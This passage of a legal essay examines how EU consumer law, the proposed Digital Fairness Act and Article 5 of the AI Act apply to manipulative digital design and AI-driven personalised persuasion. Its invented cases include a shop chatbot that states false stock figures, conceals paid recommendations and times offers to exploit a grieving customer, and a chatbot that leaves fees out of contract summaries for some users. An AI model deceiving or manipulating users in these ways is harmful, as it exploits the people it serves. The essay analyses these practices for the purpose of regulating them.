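Supporters also expect stronger enforcement, since the Commission could itself investigate some infringements that affect consumers across the EU and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), its director general, Agustín Reyna, calls the act "much-needed" and complains of cancellation mazes and "low stock" warnings. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign network European Digital Rights, cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion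 euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal still thinks the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

Technology companies argue that the EU does not need another law. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission's consultation that existing rules already address these harms. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, sets out the case of CCIA Europe, an industry trade association that wants authorities to enforce the current rules consistently first. The association warns that several regulators would oversee similar practices under different laws, and that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication.

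The example about reminders is good, and lawmakers could fix the problem it shows with an exception for security prompts. The general argument is weaker. Better enforcement of the UCPD would catch more false countdowns and hidden fees, but it would not help an authority that cannot prove how a grey button affects the average consumer.

CCIA Europe also worries that companies would have to monitor people's behaviour and process sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable. The 2005 directive already contains a duty to foresee vulnerability, but the duty becomes more demanding when the vulnerability can be debt or addiction instead of age. The draft articles on personalised advertising and pricing state that traders need not process extra data to find out whether someone is a minor or, for pricing, vulnerable. Adding a similar sentence to Article 5(3) would address much of this concern.

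As of December 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to agree on a text for the proposed act. Its rules would apply twelve months after it enters into force, so the UCPD and the Compass Banca test will govern manipulative design until at least the end of 2027.

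## AI-driven personalised persuasion, 2024 to 2026

The abstract and keywords of Yang and Leiser's article mention neither AI nor personalisation. Leiser later wrote about both subjects without Yang. *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act* (Leiser, 2024) makes a new argument about AI and cites the joint article on two fairly traditional points, the extras that Ryanair's website preselected and the information gap between companies and users.

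That argument concerns personalised persuasion, in which a company uses data about one person to adapt the content, timing or form of its influence to them. An ordinary countdown timer is not personalised, because everyone sees the same clock. Leiser imagines a system that learns that a particular user gives in to urgency more than to other tactics and then bombards that user with urgent messages. Another system might give intricately worded offers to people with dyslexia.

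### What regulators have found so far

In *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, Leiser and Santos (2024) analysed around 118 decisions that data protection, consumer and competition authorities had taken by the end of January 2023. The authorities hardly ever used the term "dark pattern", so Leiser and Santos applied it themselves. They did not count how many of the decisions involved dark patterns.

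Yang and Leiser sort dark patterns by how hard they are to detect, not by how much harm they do. Anyone looking at the screen can spot a "visible" pattern, such as a preselected option. A "darker" pattern takes some investigation to detect. In a 2016 Italian case, for example, Edates tied customers to premium subscriptions after a free trial without their knowledge. The "darkest" patterns are in the system's code and data processing, where an algorithm may decide what each user sees.

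Leiser and Santos conclude that the UCPD and data protection law deal adequately with the first two kinds of pattern but not with the darkest. They found no decision specifically about a darkest pattern, and accept that this may reflect a lack of evidence or enforcement capacity. Authorities can only decide cases they have noticed, and the sample ends two months after ChatGPT's release, so the absence of such decisions is weak evidence about whether the directive applies.

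Some hidden designs look easy to bring under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Leiser and Santos mention that Google kept storing location data after users had switched location tracking off, a practice that led to a settlement of nearly 392 million dollars in the United States. Users couldn't see the storage, but they had good reason to think the setting stopped it. A European claimant could argue under Article 6, without explaining any algorithm, that the setting was misleading. Leiser's 2024 article also describes services that deliberately respond more slowly at important moments, such as when a user tries to opt out. That delay is also in the code, but an investigator could measure it with a stopwatch and argue that it is a disproportionate barrier under Article 9.

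In *Deceptive Design and Minors*, a report on the Dutch government's official publications site, Leiser says that the UCPD mainly covers visible manipulation and lacks provisions for manipulation at system level. This is a fair description of most of the blacklist, but it is too pessimistic about the directive's other tests, which depend on how a practice affects consumers' decisions, wherever the trader has put it. In *Dark Patterns, Deceptive Design and the Law* (2025), Leiser develops the distinction between surface tricks and manipulation built into a system's architecture, and again argues that existing laws fail to deal with deceptive design.

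Leiser and Santos divide the darkest patterns further, into deterministic and stochastic systems. A deterministic system follows a fixed but hidden logic, so an outside auditor could inspect it and work out why a user received a particular recommendation. A stochastic system can give different outputs for the same input, and even its developers may be unable to explain them. Leiser and Santos think detecting manipulation in a stochastic system requires inside information.

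The division is less clear in practice, because a machine-learning system can give the same answer every time and still be impossible to explain. Randomness doesn't always prevent proof either. An authority could ask a shop's chatbot the same question a thousand times and count how often it falsely claimed that stock was low, without needing to know why it did so.

### A shopping chatbot under the directive

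In an invented case, a woman tells a furniture shop's chatbot at two in the morning that she needs a mattress and has hardly slept since her husband left. The chatbot recommends one for 900 euros and says that only two remain, though the warehouse holds hundreds. It doesn't mention that the manufacturer pays the shop for such recommendations. She leaves without buying, but the shop's software has classed her as distressed. At two the next morning it sends her a small discount and a message saying that she deserves a good night's sleep, and she buys the mattress.

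If a shop's chatbot gives a customer a false stock figure, that is a misleading statement about availability under Article 6. The customer's lawyer needs the chat transcript and the shop's stock records. The shop might reply that the language model generated the figure without being instructed to, but an order to stop the practice does not depend on intention. It also makes little difference if the chatbot told another customer "only five left", since each statement is false.

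The hidden payment falls under Article 7, because the shop has concealed the commercial intent behind the recommendation. Number 11a of the blacklist, which the EU added in 2019, may also apply. It prohibits showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone has paid for a product's higher ranking. A court would have to accept that a chatbot's answer to a product question is a search result, which seems reasonable when the customer has asked which mattress to buy. She cannot see the shop's contract with the manufacturer, but an authority can ask for it, and the contract is the same whatever the chatbot tells each customer.

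The offer at two in the morning is a much harder case. Article 9's factor on exploiting misfortune covers only circumstances "of which the trader is aware". If the shop's database labels the customer as distressed and the shop uses that label to time its offers, the shop should count as aware even if no employee has read her messages. But a machine-learning system might have no such label, and might have learnt only that people who use certain words tend to buy when they get an offer at night. Nobody at the shop would know that the system was exploiting distress, though the customer would receive the same message. Her lawyer would still have to show that a kind message and a discount amounted to pressure.

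The average-consumer test is also a problem. If the shop has a category for distressed customers, the court could use the average member of that group as the benchmark. If there is no such category, the court may consider customers in general, most of whom would ignore the message.

Suppose that 50 of the shop's 1,000 customers are in distress, and that well-timed offers raise the share of them who buy from 10% to 50% without affecting anyone else. The 20 extra sales raise the purchase rate by 40 percentage points among distressed customers but by only 2 points among all customers, and a judge could easily regard that 2-point increase as trivial.

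It would make more sense to treat the shop's method of choosing and timing its offers as the commercial practice than to judge each message separately. An authority could then compare customers who received timed offers with similar customers who got them at random hours. That comparison would also be the most direct way to meet the requirement in Compass Banca that the effect be duly established in the specific situation.

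Personalised persuasion is hard to document. A consumer group's test buyer who has a new account and hasn't mentioned any personal troubles probably wouldn't see it. Leiser and Santos suggest running many automated visitors with different settings, but they warn that any differences could come from A/B testing, timing or chance instead of personalisation. The shop's own logs would be far better evidence. Leiser's report on minors proposes requiring platforms to audit their algorithms regularly for manipulation of children, and a duty to keep usable records would help adults too.

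### How much personalisation adds

The main experiment in Leiser's 2024 article was run by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues and did not involve a language model. Participants completed a questionnaire about their susceptibility to different kinds of persuasion, which the researchers used to draw up a "persuasion profile" for each person. The participants then tried to snack less between meals and reported their snacking by text message. They did not know that the texts they received contained persuasive content, which varied between groups. People whose texts matched their profiles changed their habits more than the others.

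Leiser overstates the result when he calls it "a testament to the potency" of such design. The article reports a significant difference but not its size, and the participants reported their own behaviour. More importantly, they were already trying to snack less, so the messages helped them do something they wanted to do. It is probably harder to sell someone a mattress she doesn't want, or to persuade her to keep a subscription she meant to cancel.

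In 2024 Leiser and Santos knew of no substantial evidence that companies were widely using personalised dark patterns to exploit individual vulnerabilities, although the OECD expected the practice to grow. The European Commission's 2022 behavioural study reported a gap in the evidence on how personalised patterns affect decisions, and recommended more research that avoids invasive data collection and does not exploit participants' vulnerabilities. Those limits are sensible, but they make it difficult to test the cases that people worry about most.

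Companies may not need personalisation to get large effects. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, even mild, non-personalised dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups. An authority with a limited budget could still do a lot of good by acting against designs that are the same for every visitor.

For a claim under the directive, the comparison is with no unfair practice at all, so it doesn't matter much whether a personalised message works better than a generic one. If a false stock warning persuades 20% of customers and a personalised version persuades 21%, personalisation has added very little, but both versions are misleading. The extra effect matters mainly when the complaint is about the personalisation itself, as with the offer at two in the morning.

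Leiser and Santos expected companies to use language models to deliver terms and conditions and privacy policies, and feared that this would allow more hidden manipulation. For example, a chatbot might summarise a phone contract accurately for most people but leave out the cancellation fee for customers it predicts will object. Even though the full contract would include the fee, a customer could argue under Article 7 that the company had hidden it.

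### Pressure that nobody notices

Fabrizio Esposito and Thaís Ferreira argue in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* that the directive can apply to influence that consumers are hardly aware of. They write about "hyper-engaging dark patterns", interfaces that use big data analytics and features of human psychology to make people spend more time on a service. Social media platforms are their main example.

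Yang and Leiser explain why people keep returning to an app by pointing to the brain's dopamine system, which they say responds more strongly to anticipating a reward than to receiving it. A notification prompts someone to open the app. She may find many likes on her photo or none, and the uncertainty makes her want to look again. She then posts another photo, which gives her another reason to return. An algorithm also learns which content keeps her watching.

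Esposito and Ferreira treat the choice to keep using a platform, and for how long, as a transactional decision. They doubt that the design is misleading, because telling people how it works would not protect them from it. They therefore turn to undue influence, but this requires pressure, and the legal scholar Philipp Hacker objects that "one cannot be pressured without noticing it". If Hacker is right, the most effective manipulation would never count as aggressive, because its targets wouldn't notice it.

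Esposito and Ferreira reply that social scientists sometimes use "pressure" for any manipulation. They argue that people can also notice pressure without understanding it, as when a shopper sees that an offer is limited but doesn't realise how scarcity affects her judgement. The directive does not require physical force or the threat of it, which suggests that "pressure" has a broad meaning. They add that the Court of Justice often prefers the interpretation that protects consumers better. They also point to newer EU laws, including the Digital Services Act, that protect people's decisions from manipulative interfaces.

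The reply about the limited offer is right that pressure need not be physical, but it helps only when the consumer has noticed something. The newer laws arguably count against Esposito and Ferreira, since the EU chose the word "manipulates" for the Digital Services Act and could have used it in the 2005 directive. Orange Polska gives them some support, because the Court said that conduct which "confuses his thinking" can be aggressive. But the same judgment refers to actively forcing the consumer's will, and in Compass Banca, decided after their article appeared, the Court held that framing does not in itself involve pressure.

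Esposito and Ferreira are not quite right to add that nothing in the directive's wording refers to the trader's state of mind, since Article 9 mentions a circumstance of which the trader is aware. Their broader point still holds, because awareness is part of only one factor on Article 9's list and the Court has not required every factor in every case.

Yang and Leiser's fallback, the general clause in Article 5, looks more promising for unnoticed influence because it does not require pressure. They argue that, under its standard of professional diligence, consumers can expect a trader to respect their autonomy, and that a practice doesn't become honest just because the whole industry has adopted it. In the mattress case, a court could more easily find that a decent shop does not use a customer's grief to time its offers than that the shop coerced her.

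Distortion remains hard to prove under either rule. Esposito and Ferreira cite a review of research on social media and adolescents' mental health. Most of the earlier reviews it covers found small to moderate associations. Studies of individuals found negative effects on wellbeing in about 10% to 15% of adolescents, positive effects in a similar share, and little or no effect in most. These studies measured wellbeing, not transactional decisions, but they show how an average can hide harm to a minority. Esposito and Ferreira admit that lawyers lack guidance on how to turn such findings into a judgment about the average consumer. They want to shift the burden of proof to traders, but say that the Court's case law currently rules this out.

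The Digital Services Act may help with the largest platforms. It requires them to assess the risks of their services every year, including the risk that an interface encourages addiction, and to take reasonable measures against the risks they find. A regulator can act on these duties without first identifying a consumer who made a particular decision.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulative techniques and Article 5(1)(b) with the exploitation of vulnerable people. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published non-binding guidelines on its prohibitions that month.

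| | UCPD, outside the blacklist | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Traders dealing with consumers | Anyone who markets, puts into service or uses the AI system | The same |
| Technique | Misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
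| Distortion | A transactional decision the average consumer would not otherwise have taken | An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision, leading to a different decision | Material distortion of behaviour |
| Harm | No separate requirement | Significant harm, actual or likely | Significant harm, actual or likely |

The distortion test in Article 5(1)(a) closely resembles the directive's, so an authority has much the same difficulty showing what a person would otherwise have done. It must also prove significant harm.

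The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. During the negotiations, the European Parliament added purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and the reference to informed decisions. The agreed text also replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm". The Regulatory Review's summary of Leiser's criticism used the older wording, which makes the prohibition look narrower than it is.

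Leiser, working from a leaked version of the agreed text, objects that nobody knows exactly when an influence is "beyond a person's consciousness". One of the article's examples is a system that detects a user's boredom and plays an imperceptible sound to keep her online. That case is clear but perhaps not very important, because a meta-analysis that Leiser and Santos cite found that subliminal stimuli had a negligible effect. The text quoted in the same article also covers purposefully deceptive techniques, although Leiser writes at times as if every prohibited technique had to be subliminal. A chatbot that openly lies can therefore fall under Article 5(1)(a) if the other conditions are met.

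Leiser's objection about harm is stronger. An authority has to connect a particular technique to a particular decision and then to significant harm, although many other things may have influenced the user. In the report on minors, Leiser accepts that the harm can be economic or psychological but says it must be more than an inconvenience. Personalised feeds and pricing could cause small losses for years without meeting that threshold. Leiser wants regulators to count cumulative harm, which would solve part of the problem.

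Some of Leiser's 2024 proposals are less convincing. Leiser would extend Article 5(1)(b) to people who are vulnerable because of suggestibility or cognitive biases, which describes nearly everyone to some degree. The proposed definition of "informed decisions" requires a complete understanding of all relevant information, outcomes and alternatives, which people rarely have when making everyday purchases. Leiser's version of Article 5(1)(a) would cover only subconscious influence that risks physical or psychological harm, so it would leave out open deception and purely financial losses, both of which the agreed text can cover.

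The mattress shop would probably escape Article 5. A broken marriage is not a disability and need not put someone in a specific social or economic situation, and paying 900 euros for a usable mattress is hardly significant harm. If the chatbot made up the stock figure without anyone intending it, the shop could also deny using a purposefully deceptive technique. Article 5 would apply much more readily to a lender whose chatbot identified people in serious debt and steered them into loans they could not repay. The mattress buyer's lawyer would do better to rely on the directive, starting with the false stock figure.
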